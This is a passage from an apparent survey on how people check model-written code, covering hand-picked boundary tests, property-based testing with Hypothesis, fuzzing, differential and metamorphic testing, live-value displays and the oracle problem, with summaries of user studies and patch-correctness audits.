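Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, observed 917 students in an introductory C course as they repaired faulty code from GPT-4o-mini. When the model's code was correct, the platform usually replaced it with a version containing a small bug, and hidden tests then revealed the failure. Students were more likely to edit the code directly, and to succeed on their next attempt, when the bug was planted than when their own prompt had produced the wrong program. However, the platform supplied the failing test, whereas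 Wen and colleagues' reviewers had to find one, and the classroom results provide no evidence that the students would have found one unaided.

### Choosing a test that a wrong program would fail

Bijlsma and colleagues asked 31 first-year students with no training in testing to test four small functions on paper. One function takes a list of daily temperatures and should return the length of the longest frost, meaning the largest number of consecutive days below zero. The researchers planted a fault in it by starting the counter for the current frost at −1 instead of 0. The function as printed also has a fault that their description of the exercise does not mention. It records a frost only when a warmer day ends it.

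| Temperatures | Correct answer | What the function returns |
|---|---|---|
| 3, −1, −2, 4 | 2 | 2 |
| −1, −2, 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3, −1, −2 | 2 | 0 |

The test in the top row, with a frost in the middle of the list, is the kind that comes to mind first, and it reveals neither fault. Moving the frost to either end exposes one of them. One student listed four cases: no frost, one frost, several frosts, and a frost at the beginning. The last catches the planted fault. Many others suggested only ordinary cases, such as a single test with at least one temperature below zero. Across the four exercises, 33 sets of tests contained only ordinary cases.

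Most of the students believed they tested systematically, but most could think of tests only by looking at code. When an exercise supplied no code, they tried to imagine some. That exercise, which asked for tests of a function that recognises palindromes, also produced the most sets with only ordinary cases, 14 of the 33. The exercises differed in other ways too, so the missing code may not be the cause. But the result is consistent with what happened to Wen and colleagues' reviewers, who had to invent tests for programs they could not follow. Someone who normally gets test ideas from code has to get them from the specification when the code is unreadable.

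Reviewers can use the specification to choose what to test. Boundary tests use the first or last item, the shortest permitted input, and values just on either side of a limit. Ties matter when the task asks for the largest, smallest or most frequent item. Large inputs can reveal that a program is too slow or that a number is too large for it to store. Invalid inputs test whether the program rejects what it should. *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* (2025) recommends similar targets, including boundary conditions, values of the wrong type and error handling. It adds numerical stability, meaning whether small rounding errors grow into large ones.

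When pairs tie, the letter-pair function returns the one that made its first appearance last, not the alphabetically first. A conscientious reviewer might begin with these three tests, each of which has a sensible reason behind it:

| Input | Reason for trying it | Correct answer | What the function returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ab" | Shortest permitted string | "ab" | "ab" |
| "aaaa" | Overlapping pairs | "aa" | "aa" |
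| "cab" | A tie | "ab" | "ab" |

All three tests pass. The reviewer considered ties in the third, but it passes because the last tied pair happens to be the right answer, as with "nanan" in the original test suite.

Reordering the same letters as "abc" exposes the fault. The pairs are now "ab" and "bc", and the answer should be "ab", but the function returns "bc". The "cab" test is still worth keeping, because the faulty repair with `>` passes "abc" and fails "cab". A program is likely to pass both tests only if it picks the alphabetically first of the tied pairs.

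The other kinds of test are less useful here. A long English text with the spaces removed will usually have one pair that is clearly the most common, so it won't test how the function handles ties, and few reviewers would count the pairs by hand to check the result. Given an empty string, the function returns an empty string, but the task only covers inputs of at least two letters, so there is no correct answer to compare that with. Treating it as a failure would be the same kind of mistake as the badly formatted tests that led Wen and colleagues to drop some of their recruits.

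Many people would also type "abc" without thinking about ties. They would find the fault only if they worked out the answer before seeing the output, or stopped to ask why the answer should be "bc" rather than "ab". Without a written expected answer, they could easily accept "bc" by mistake, because it is a real pair from the string and looks plausible.

Reviewers can use a program that generates inputs or a model that proposes tests to help them think of unusual inputs. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compared tests in open-source projects and scored them on the variety of edge cases they covered. Tests written by coding agents scored 0.62, and tests written by people scored 0.32. But the human tests gave more consistent results from one run to the next, and only 1.46% of their assertions (the statements of what the result should be) were ambiguous or impossible to classify, compared with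 11.58% for the agents' tests.

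## Can fuzzing and property checks find what hand-picked tests miss?

Generated inputs can expose faults that hand-picked tests miss, because a computer can run thousands of them in the time a reviewer takes to write one test, and many will be ones no reviewer would think to try. But the reviewer still has to decide which inputs are valid and what a correct output must satisfy, and a mistake about either can let a wrong program pass every run.

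### From valid inputs to a failing example

In property-based testing, the reviewer writes down a property and a library checks it on many generated inputs. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) defines the method compactly. A program f turns an input x into an output f(x), and a precondition pre(x) is true when x is valid. The aim is to check that

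for all x: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))

The property P should hold for every valid input and its output. There are usually too many inputs to try them all, so the test checks a sample.

For the letter-pair function, the valid inputs are strings of at least two lowercase letters. The reviewer describes these to a generator and then states what must be true of the answer. With Hypothesis, a Python library for property-based testing, the whole test could look like this:

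```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

LETTERS = "abcdefghijklmnopqrstuvwxyz"

@given(st.text(alphabet=LETTERS, min_size=2))
def test_most_frequent_pair(s):
    answer = most_frequent_pair(s)
    pairs = [s[i:i+2] for i in range(len(s) - 1)]
    top = pairs.count(answer)
    for other in pairs:
        assert pairs.count(other) <= top
        assert not (pairs.count(other) == top and other < answer)
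```

The `@given` line sets up the generator. The first assertion checks that no pair occurs more often than the answer, and the second checks that no equally frequent pair comes before it alphabetically. The reviewer doesn't have to count the pairs in any particular string.

A generator can go wrong by making invalid inputs or by leaving out valid ones. *Spec-Driven PBT* (2026) includes instructions for a testing agent to prefer a generator that makes only valid inputs, even if it misses some, because "90% is good enough". This reduces false alarms, but a reviewer should remember that the omitted inputs may trigger a fault the tests miss.

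Suppose the test fails on "wqhdkz". Every pair occurs once, so the answer should be "dk", but the function returns "kz". The library then shrinks the input by deleting letters or replacing them with simpler ones as long as the test keeps failing. The smallest failing string is "aab", which contains "aa" and "ab" once each. The function returns "ab" instead of "aa", and a reviewer can confirm that at a glance.

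The reviewer still has to judge each failure, because the fault may be in the property or the input rather than the code. *Property-Based Testing in Practice* (Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with developers at Jane Street, a trading firm that uses the method heavily. One developer said that a property sometimes fails because the specification is wrong. Another warned that shrinking can turn a valid input into an invalid one, which then fails for no good reason. The smallest example can also mislead the reviewer about the cause. Someone who sees only "aab" might blame the doubled letter, although "abc" fails too.

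The reviewer can reuse the property to check repairs. The faulty repair with `>` fails the same test on strings such as "baa".

### Other sources of an oracle

The property above determines the right answer for every string, but few real programs have such a short specification. Other methods need only a partial specification, or use something else in its place.

Coverage-guided fuzzing requires the least work from the reviewer, who only has to supply seeds (sample inputs) and a harness (a small program that passes each input to the code under test). A fuzzer such as AFL changes the seeds at random, records which parts of the program each input reaches, keeps the inputs that reach new code, and changes those in turn. It usually counts a crash, a hang or a memory error as a failure.

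Fuzzing for crashes and memory errors suits faults like the one in the C shopping-list program, where a long item name overran its block of memory. It can also catch many wrong repairs. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes Opad, a tool that looks only for these errors. Opad rejected 321 of 427 patches that researchers had labelled wrong, though those patches came from older repair programs, not language models. In one case, a valid patch triggered a fault that already existed elsewhere in the program, so a real crash may not mean the patch is wrong.

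A fuzzer that looks only for crashes would never expose the letter-pair fault, because "aab" produces ordinary output. Coverage guidance would not help much, even when the fuzzer checks the right property. A tied count and a higher count take the same branch at `if n >= best_count`, so a string with a tie reaches no new code.

Metamorphic testing compares the outputs for two related inputs, so the reviewer needs to know how the outputs should relate but not what either should be. The strings "abca" and "bcab" contain the same three pairs, once each, in a different order. The function should therefore return the same pair for both, but it returns "ca" for the first and "ab" for the second, so at least one answer must be wrong. However, if the model had reversed the alphabetical order, so that the function always chose the last tied pair instead of the first, the function would still satisfy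 the relation on every input.

Differential testing needs a second program. For the letter-pair task, the reviewer can write a slow but simple one:

```python
def reference(s):
    pairs = [s[i:i+2] for i in range(len(s) - 1)]
    return max(sorted(pairs), key=pairs.count)
```

The reference program sorts the pairs and takes the first one with the highest count. It would be too slow for long texts, but it is short enough to check by reading. Any generated string on which the two programs disagree is worth examining. The reference should not come from the original model, which may repeat its misreading of the task.

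### How many inputs are enough?

Suppose that a fraction p of the generated inputs exposes a fault, and that the reviewer or the property recognises every failure. One input misses the fault with probability 1 − p, and n independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding the fault is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a random input has a 1% chance of triggering the fault, three inputs find it about 3% of the time and 300 find it about 95% of the time. A reviewer who writes three tests without a particular weakness in mind has a chance closer to 3%. Targeted tests can do far better, since a reviewer who suspects a problem with ties can check for it with the single input "abc".

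In the formula, p also depends on whether failures are recognized. If each failure has only a 50% chance of being noticed, the effective p falls to 0.5%, and 300 inputs find the fault about 78% of the time. If the property leaves out the rule about ties, the effective p is zero.

For the letter-pair function, p depends heavily on string length. The table assumes that each letter is random, with all 26 equally likely. The last two rows are approximations.

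| Length of each string | Share of strings that expose the fault | Strings needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 letters | 50% | 5 |
| 10 letters | 84% | 2 |
| 1,000 letters | about 33% | 8 |
| 1,000,000 letters | about 2% | about 150 |

In a ten-letter string, all nine pairs usually occur once, so they tie. The function is then right only if the last pair comes first alphabetically. In a very long string, one pair is usually the most frequent, so there is no tie. Ties would be even rarer in ordinary English of that length, because some pairs are much more common than others. A reviewer who generates only huge inputs, thinking they are the hardest test, would have difficulty finding this fault.

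The same reasoning gives a bound on the failure rate when nothing goes wrong. A fault that affects a fraction p of the inputs survives n runs with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with n clean runs, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 300 clean runs, the reviewer can say with 95% confidence that the program fails on at most about 1% of inputs. After 3,000, the limit is about 0.1%.

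The bound applies only to inputs from that generator. If a reviewer runs the letter-pair function on 50 random strings of a million letters each, there is roughly a 36% chance that all 50 runs pass, and the bound would then put the failure rate at no more than 6%. That is true for million-letter strings, where the rate is about 2%, but a user who types ten random letters will get the wrong answer 84% of the time. The bound is even less useful against an attacker, who will look for inputs that fail.

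Neither formula applies directly to coverage-guided fuzzing, because each new input depends on the earlier ones. Results also vary widely. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) compared AFL with a variant called AFLFast. On one program, a single AFL run found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and a single AFLFast run found about 800. Over 30 runs, however, AFLFast had the higher median, at about 1,250 compared with about 400 for AFL. On another program, AFL started from an empty file and found no crashes in the first 13 hours but 39 by the end of 24, so a reviewer who stopped after half a day would have missed them all.

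### How people get on with these tools

For many people, the main difficulty with fuzzing is getting the fuzzer to run. In *A Qualitative Usability Evaluation of the Clang Static Analyzer and libFuzzer*, Plöger, Meier and Smith (2021) gave the two bug-finding tools to 32 master's students and six players of competitive hacking games. Most could run the static analyzer, which examines C code without executing it, with little trouble, but they had severe problems getting libFuzzer, a coverage-guided fuzzer, to run at all.

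A larger experiment had similar results. In *A Usability Evaluation of AFL and libFuzzer with CS Students*, Plöger, Meier and Smith (2023) asked 47 students to work with both fuzzers for up to 20 hours each. Only 17 finished all the tasks, and even they found some of the steps confusing. AFL did better than libFuzzer overall.

Students new to fuzzing may struggle more than professional reviewers would, and a coding agent can now write much of the setup. But a reviewer who uses an agent for this should check which functions the harness calls, since a fuzzer can run all night on code unrelated to the change.

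The developers Goldstein and colleagues interviewed had far more experience. Those who answered a background questionnaire had a median of six years' experience with property-based testing. In 10 of the 30 interviews, developers said it had found bugs their other methods missed. This supports the case for generated inputs, but it relies on developers' memories. The researchers also recruited mainly people who already used property-based testing, and found only two critics. The interviewers themselves do research on the method.

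Even these developers found properties hard to write. In 16 interviews, they said this step slowed them down, and one said the most common way to fail was not knowing what to test. Another said he could tell at a glance whether a particular output was acceptable, but found it very hard to turn that judgement into a rule.

Most interviewees avoided the problem by using the method only where a property was obvious. The most common choice, mentioned in 17 interviews, was to compare the code with a reference program. Eleven described round-trip properties, such as checking that decoding an encoded message gives back the original. Seven simply tried to make the program crash. A reviewer of model-written code can't be this selective, because they have to judge whatever the model was asked to write, including programs with no obvious property.

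Many real inputs, such as valid postal addresses or well-formed XML documents, almost never appear by chance, so developers have to write special generators for them. Several called this tedious. Some also set strict time limits on testing, from 50 milliseconds to 30 seconds. If one run takes a millisecond, the shortest limit allows 50 inputs, and 50 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 6%.

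Passing tests also seem to discourage further checking. In 11 interviews, developers said they did not think as hard as they should about whether their tests were effective. Some had seen a property catch a couple of bugs and decided it was good enough, while others trusted the generator the library supplied. This resembles over-reliance on a model, except that the developer is trusting a test they set up themselves.

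Properties may help reviewers more when they read someone else's tests. In 18 interviews, developers said that properties were useful in code review, and one contrasted a short property with the thousands of lines of tests they dreaded reading. The evidence that properties help reviewers is indirect, because none of these studies measured how often reviewers accept wrong model-written programs with and without a property check.

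### Comparing a model's patch with the developers' fix

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) gives more direct evidence on whether generated tests can expose faults in model-written code. This is the audit mentioned earlier, which covered 877 patches from three coding systems that had all passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. Those tests come only from the files that the original developers changed along with their fix, so the researchers first ran all the other tests in each project, and 68 patches (7.8%) failed. A reviewer can also run a project's existing tests before generating any inputs.

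The researchers then built PatchDiff, which looks for differences in behaviour between a model's patch and the developers' fix. It finds functions that existing tests call and that lead to the changed code, and picks up to ten of them. For each function, a small model, GPT-4o-mini, gets both patches and tries ten times to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. PatchDiff runs each promising test 20 times on both versions and discards those with unstable results. Because the model chooses inputs based on both patches, the arithmetic for random inputs does not apply.

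PatchDiff flagged 260 patches, 215 of which had passed every test in their project. The first author checked 77 patches by hand, reading the issue, both patches and the test results, and discussed unclear cases with a second author. They judged 22 patches wrong. Of those, 11 had passed all the developers' tests, so the generated tests exposed faults that the existing suite had missed.

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a Python library for mathematics. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating an ordinary point raised an error about imaginary coordinates. The developers corrected the check for imaginary numbers, but the model's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. Ordinary points now worked, so the original tests passed. The generated test used a point with an imaginary coordinate, which the model's patch accepted. To find the same fault by reading the code, a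 reviewer would have to look up how two other functions behaved.

In one of the 51 undecidable cases, Matplotlib, a plotting library, could not save certain figures to a file. The model's patch fixed this but left a reloaded figure without its canvas, the object that draws it on screen, whereas the developers' fix kept the canvas available. The issue did not specify what should happen to the canvas. Testing more inputs would have shown the same difference again, but not which behaviour was right.

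From the 22 confirmed cases and the failures that PatchDiff had not flagged, Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of the passing patches were wrong. They say this inflated the systems' scores by 6.4 percentage points on average, although their abstract gives 6.2. If all 51 undecidable patches were also wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from unclear requirements. *Decided or Open?* (2026) points out that a leaderboard that counts every unrefuted patch as solved reports the best case.

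The developers' fix can also be a misleading reference. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes an older set of 257 patches that researchers had labelled correct, 16 of which showed discrepancies under generated tests. Closer inspection showed that ten of the 16 were mislabelled, but the other six were false alarms, caused partly by invalid inputs and by quirks of the reference fixes. The paper also notes that when Yu and colleagues strengthened the SWE-bench tests, they had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests depended on details of the reference fix.

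Someone reviewing a new patch rarely has a reference fix to compare it with, but they do have the old version of the program. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) compares the patched program with that version. The tool traces which public functions lead to the changed code, has a model write tests that call them, and gives the model feedback on which changed lines the tests have not yet reached. It then reports any difference in output or error type. It found a difference in 78.2% of 463 proposed changes to open-source Python projects.

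That figure counts changes in behaviour, which may or may not be faults. If a patch is only meant to tidy the code, any difference is suspicious. A bug fix is meant to change behaviour, so the reviewer has to separate the intended change from side effects. In the SymPy case, comparing the old and new versions would have shown that ordinary points now worked, and also that imaginary ones no longer raised an error, which is the difference to question.

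A generated test can reproduce the original bug and still misjudge patches. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated model-written tests on 619 tasks with 82,579 candidate patches. The best system's tests failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference fix in 59.29% of tasks. They also accepted every correct patch in the sample and rejected every wrong one in only 9.21% of tasks. This standard is demanding, since one misjudged patch counts as a failure for the whole task. The benchmarks' own imperfect tests also determined which patches were labelled correct.

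### Faults that no number of runs will show

A wrong property can hide a fault on every input. To guard against this, a reviewer can plant a fault in the code and see whether the test fails. Developers described doing this in seven of the Jane Street interviews. Yu and colleagues used a version of this on a large scale. They had a model write plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then generated new tests to reject them. Planting faults helps little if the reviewer has misunderstood the task, because the faults will reflect the same misunderstanding.

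Reviewers can just as easily overlook inputs that the generator never makes, because the report of a passing test may not describe which inputs it used. One Jane Street developer recalled a bug that reached published code because the generator did not produce the case he had in mind. In eight interviews, developers said they looked through some generated examples to catch such gaps. For the letter-pair function, a reviewer who looked at ten strings would see that they were all a million letters long.

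Other faults leave the output unchanged. Slow code is one example, and checks that look only at output will miss it unless the reviewer also measures time. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) compared different correct patches for 262 issues and found measurable performance differences in up to 42% of them. The models that solved the most issues tended to produce the slower patches.

Security flaws often have visible effects, but only when someone tries an attack. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) cites a benchmark in which attacks succeeded against about half of the server programs that had passed their functional tests. A generator of ordinary requests would be unlikely to produce most of these attacks, and a property about correct responses might not flag the ones it did produce. More inputs would not reveal the weak random numbers in Perry and colleagues' signing task, because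 every signature is valid.

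## Does watching a program run help reviewers judge it?

Seeing the values inside a running program can help a reviewer find a fault that doesn't show in the final output. Most of the evidence for this comes from experiments on human-written code. The main experiment on model-written code had only 17 participants, and its result was not statistically significant.

### What the intermediate values show

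The letter-pair function passes the test "nanan" although it resolves ties incorrectly. A reviewer who sees only the answer, "an", has no reason to doubt it. The values inside the function's second loop are more revealing:

| Pair examined | Its count | `best` before | `best` after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "na" | 2 | "" | "na" |
| "an" | 2 | "na" | "an" |

Both pairs occur twice, yet "an" replaces "na". That happens to be correct, since "an" comes first in the alphabet, but the function never compared the letters. A reviewer who wonders why the second pair replaced the first can try "banana", where the later pair is chosen again and the answer is wrong. So someone watching the values may notice a fault even on an input that gives the right answer. The test "abab" would not reveal this fault through either its answer or its values, because it has no tie.

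Reviewers can see the values of a program's variables as it runs in several ways. The simplest is to add print statements, but the reviewer must decide in advance what to print, and run the program again for anything they left out. A debugger shows the variables at whatever line the reviewer pauses on, but most debuggers only go forward, so a reviewer who steps past a change they wanted to see has to start again. An execution trace lets the reviewer move back and forth through the whole run, and a live display updates the values after every edit.

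Any of these may give the reviewer far too much to look at. On a random string of 1,000 letters, the first loop of the letter-pair function runs 999 times and `counts` ends up with about 520 different pairs. Larger programs produce much more data. *A Controlled Experiment for Program Comprehension through Trace Visualization* (Cornelissen, Zaidman and van Deursen, 2009) cites a case in which every two seconds of running C or C++ code produced a gigabyte of trace data.

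### Live values compared with a run button

Ferdowsi and colleagues tested whether a live display helps people judge a model's suggestions. Eight of their 17 participants (15 students and two professional engineers) used an editor that showed live values beside the code. The other nine used the same editor with a Run button and an output panel instead, and could add print statements. Since both groups could run the code, the experiment compared easier and harder ways of running it and did not test whether running code helps more than only reading it.

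Participants had ten minutes for each of two main tasks, and for each task they received five suggestions that the researchers had collected from models beforehand. All five suggestions for the letter-pair task were wrong. The other task was to calculate statistics about small, medium and large dogs using pandas, a Python library for working with tables. The program had to fill in each missing value with the average for dogs of the same size. Two of the five suggestions were correct.

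The researchers checked whether each participant was right about the correctness of their code. Participants who identified a fault but ran out of time to fix it still counted as successful. This measure suits a study of review because a reviewer doesn't have to repair the code.

| Outcome | Live values (8 people) | Run button (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Letter pairs: accepted a wrong program | 0 | 3 |
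| Dog statistics: ran out of time before reaching a verdict | 0 | 3 |

Ferdowsi and colleagues describe the three wrong acceptances as over-reliance and the three timeouts as under-reliance. The participants who timed out had not yet decided whether the code was correct, so the timeouts were not false rejections. One person failed both tasks, so the six failures came from five people.

All six failures were in the group without live values, but the difference was not significant for either task (p = 0.206 for each). If three failures occurred at random among 17 people, all three would be in the same group about 21% of the time. With groups this small, a task would have needed at least five failures, all in one group, for the p-value to fall below 0.05.

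Of the three people who accepted a wrong letter-pair program, one never ran it. The other two ran only one suggestion on the input they had been given and did not notice that the input contained a tie. Running the other suggestions on the same input, a simple form of differential testing, would have shown them different answers. One of these two said that reading the comments was a key reason for their choice, and the suggestion they chose began with the false comment about ties.

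Five of the eight people with live values found the problem by noticing that several pairs had the same count. The other three tried their own test cases or read the code. Only one person in the group with the Run button found the problem through intermediate values. This supports the researchers' explanation that people look at these values more often when it takes little effort.

However, the researchers supplied an input that contained a tie. If they had supplied "abab", the display would have shown nothing suspicious, and participants would have had to think of ties themselves. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a live display works when reviewers must find a revealing input on their own.

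The effort of running code was easier to see on the dog task. One of the three people who timed out ran several suggestions but saw output from only one, because the others contained no print statement. Another added a print statement to each suggestion, then forgot which ones had looked promising. The third tried to combine pieces of several suggestions by printing what each piece produced. People with live values spent a median of 14% of their time in the panel that listed the suggestions, compared with 30% for the other group (p = 0.02). They also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration, and felt they had performed better.

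Live values brought no such relief on the letter-pair task. Ferdowsi and colleagues suggest that participants spent most of their effort there repairing the code. Everyone with live values tried to repair it, compared with two thirds of the other group. Participants with live values were also slightly less confident that their programs would work on new inputs, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

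People used the values differently on the two tasks. They tended to treat the dog program as if it only had to work on the table in front of them, and one participant reported mostly watching the values and not looking closely at the code. Five people with live values also added their own calculations, such as the average of a few cells, and compared them with the program's output, which gave them a check that did not come from the model. The same approach is less reliable for the letter-pair function, which must work on any string, because correct values for one input are little evidence that the function works on others.

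The suggestions came from GitHub Copilot and text-davinci-003, a now obsolete OpenAI model. The programs were short enough to display in full. No later study appears to have repeated the comparison with more people, newer models or the large changes that coding agents make.

### Traces and debuggers for code that people wrote

Experiments on older tools had more participants or larger programs, and some found clear benefits. Cornelissen and colleagues asked 34 people, including students, researchers and industry developers, questions about Checkstyle, a 57,000-line Java program that checks code against style rules. Half used only Eclipse, a standard programming environment, while the other half also had Extravis, which displays a recorded run on a single screen. The Extravis group could explore two recordings, which contained 31,260 and 17,126 calls between parts of the program.

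On the six questions the researchers analysed, people with traces averaged 17.9 points out of 24, compared with 12.5 for the others. People with traces also took less time, averaging 60 minutes instead of 77. Both differences were significant.

The biggest gain was on a question about the calls between two parts of the program. Some of the code involved was inherited, meaning it was defined in a more general part of the program and reused. People with only Eclipse had to search several files to work out what would run. People with Extravis could highlight the two parts and see the calls that had taken place. They averaged 3.5 points out of 4, compared with 1.6 for the group with only Eclipse.

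Traces did not help on a question about how Checkstyle handles a warning, where people with Extravis were slower and scored lower. The question had no obvious starting point, so they did not know what to look for in the recording. Most of the others chose one style check and followed its warning through the code. Cornelissen and colleagues left this question and another late one out of the totals because some participants had run out of time. Including both lowers the trace group's lead in points from 43% to roughly 32%. The researchers also designed Extravis and graded the answers, although Checkstyle's lead developer reviewed their answer key.

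The type of display also matters. In *Comparing Trace Visualizations*, Fittkau, Finke and colleagues (2015) compared Extravis with another tool, ExplorViz, and reported significantly more correct answers with ExplorViz.

Once a reviewer has spotted a wrong output, a debugging tool such as the Whyline can help trace it back to its cause. *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline* (Ko and Myers, 2009) gives the example of a painting program that draws lines in the wrong colour. The user records a run, clicks on a line and chooses a question about why it has that colour. The tool then shows the steps that set the colour, which lead to code that reads the green slider where it should read the blue one. A similar tool for the letter-pair function could take a reviewer from the answer "na" to the comparison `2 >= 2`.

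Ko and Myers gave 20 master's students two real bug reports from ArgoUML, a 150,000-line program for designing software, and up to 30 minutes for each. Ten students used the Whyline, and ten used an ordinary debugger in the same interface.

| Bug | Solved with the Whyline | Solved with the debugger |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a checkbox that does nothing | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Fix a menu that omits items with the same name | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

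Both differences were significant, and Whyline users solved the checkbox problem about twice as fast. Neither group could edit the program, and Ko and Myers acknowledge that this may have affected the difference, because developers often debug by changing code and seeing what happens.

The larger problem in applying this result to review is that participants learned from the bug reports what was wrong. Reviewers often have to discover that themselves, and the Whyline has no information about what a program is supposed to do. It helped people find the faulty code, but they could still take a long time to understand the fault. They rarely used the tool to ask why something had not happened, and those who did tended to find the wait of up to about a minute frustrating. A reviewer would need to ask such questions to investigate an omission, such as the letter-pair function's missing comparison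 of letters.

### Displays of what the agent did

Several tools from 2026 help people examine an agent's transcript rather than the values in the program it wrote. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) tested one called VibeTrace with 20 people who had used coding agents. They answered multiple-choice questions about ten recorded sessions, some shown as a visual summary and others as the agent's ordinary log. The researchers report that the summaries helped people understand the sessions and locate errors faster and more accurately.

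*AgentStepper* (2026) likewise asked people what an agent had done and had them look for bugs in the agent's own software. One bug prevented an agent from applying its changes to the code. *TraceView* (2026) asked five researchers whether a transcript viewer seemed clear and useful, and did not aim to test the viewer's effect statistically.

These tools could help a reviewer notice that an agent never ran the tests or that its changes were never saved. But none of the three studies measured how often people accept a wrong program. A clearer transcript may also make the agent's explanation more persuasive.

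Other recent work does display program values, but for teaching. *AI-Generated Traces for Novice Programmers* (Noviello, Overklift Vaupel Klein and colleagues, 2026) compared narrated animations of running code with written explanations in courses with 1,112 students. The study measured learning and engagement, not whether students could judge a model's code. Reviewers using such animations would need to make sure the values came from a real run, because a model can make up plausible ones.

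### Judging a program by using it

Many people check code without looking at intermediate values. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) classified scientists' accounts of how they check code from an assistant. About 53% said they ran it to see whether it worked without errors, 23% described examining its output, 16% described looking at a plot or other image, and 3% mentioned a test suite. The scientists may do more than they mentioned, but a run without errors is a very weak check.

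Sometimes reviewers can learn almost as much from the finished result as from a live display. In another of Ferdowsi and colleagues' tasks, participants made a chart in which they could see the effect of each line of code. The two groups spent about 8% and 9% of their time in the suggestion panel. The researchers think live values added little because the chart already made the code easy to check.

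Zhuo and colleagues built BigCodeArena on the assumption that people judge code more reliably after running it. Over five months in 2025, the platform collected about 14,000 conversations involving ten models. It displayed the two competing models' results at the same time so that users would not favour the faster one. Users could vote for either model, call a tie, or say that both were bad. The researchers kept 4,731 votes from conversations that had at least two turns and in which the code had been run.

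Everyone who cast these votes could see the code run, so the votes can't show whether running it improved people's judgement. Zhuo and colleagues instead asked 15 models to predict how people had voted, first from the conversation and code alone, and then with execution results such as error messages or screenshots as well.

| Model acting as judge | Agreement with human votes, without output | With output |
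|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

Thirteen of the 15 models did better when shown the programs' output, and the best matched the human vote about two-thirds of the time. Some improvement is unsurprising, because the people had voted after seeing the programs run. The models saw only the opening screen of an interactive program, whereas people could click through it.

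The votes also record which program people preferred, not whether either program was correct. "Both bad" comes closest to rejecting a program, but the researchers combined it with "tie" for this test. A model that rated both programs excellent could therefore be counted as agreeing with a person who thought both were useless.

### What a finished result hides

If the program for the dog statistics filled in missing values with the average for all dogs, instead of the average for dogs of the same size, the final table would be wrong but its numbers would look reasonable. To catch the mistake, a reviewer would have to see the filled-in values or recalculate a few of them.

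People who don't program have fewer ways to judge model-written code. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in a model's analyses of television sales. The participants saw the results and a written description of the method, but could not see the code or run anything. The researchers had checked that the descriptions matched the code. They also warned participants that the model often made mistakes, and offered a bonus to those who found the most flaws.

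In one task, the model had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed. In a second survey, the researchers divided the descriptions into separate steps, and eight of nine people noticed the same flaw. When the description also listed alternatives to each step, only four of nine noticed it. The groups are too small for firm conclusions, but the results suggest that making a step visible can help people spot a fault and that too much detail can distract them.

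Participants were worse at noticing what an analysis had left out. In another task, the model looked for ways to increase sales but considered only values within the past ranges of advertising budgets and other figures. None of the ten participants pointed out that a company could spend more than it ever had. Rerunning the analysis would not have made this omission obvious, because the program would still have recommended a plausible budget.

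Spreadsheets also hide how a result was computed, because a cell normally shows only a formula's answer. *TableTalk* (2025), a study of a spreadsheet assistant, found that people did very little testing or debugging. Evaluators later found formula errors in spreadsheets made with the assistant and in those made with the comparison tool.

One remedy is to show a formula's steps in the spreadsheet. *Co-audit* (2023) describes ColDeco, a tool that splits a generated formula into helper columns and flags rows that may need a closer look. For a formula that builds initials from people's names, one helper column shows the first and middle initials before the formula adds the last. A reviewer could use it to check what happens when someone has no middle name. ColDeco also describes each column in words. These descriptions may repeat the model's misunderstanding, but the column's values come from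 running the formula.

Even a careful user of a finished program will miss some problems. Ordinary use would not reveal the database flaws that Perry and colleagues found, for example. Code can also work well but be hard to change later. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), people wrote programs that worked better with a model's help, but those programs averaged 76.1 on an automatic measure of maintainability, compared with 86.0 for programs written without it. A reviewer would have to read the source code to see that difference.

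## Can reviewers tell whether an output is right, and does it matter who proposed it?

After running a program, a reviewer still has to determine whether its output is correct. Software researchers call this the oracle problem. A crash is easy to recognise as a failure, but for most outputs the reviewer must either work out the right answer or judge one that someone else proposes. In the largest experiment on judging proposed answers, the typical participant misjudged about one in five.

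The proposed answer often comes from the program itself or from the model that wrote it. A proposal can help the reviewer by making a vague requirement concrete, or mislead them by offering something plausible to agree with. The evidence so far is clearer for the help than for the harm, mainly because the only experiment that compared ways of asking for an answer was small and was not designed to measure the harm.

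### Expected answers copied from the code

Some test generators look only at the code. They choose inputs, run the program, and record whatever it returns as the expected answer. Honfi and Micskei (2019), in *Classifying generated white-box tests*, give the example of a function that should add up a given number of elements in a list but stops one element too early. On the list 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, a generator might produce these two tests:

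| Elements to add | Correct sum | Expected answer in the test | Result of running the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| The first four | 22 | 15 | Pass |

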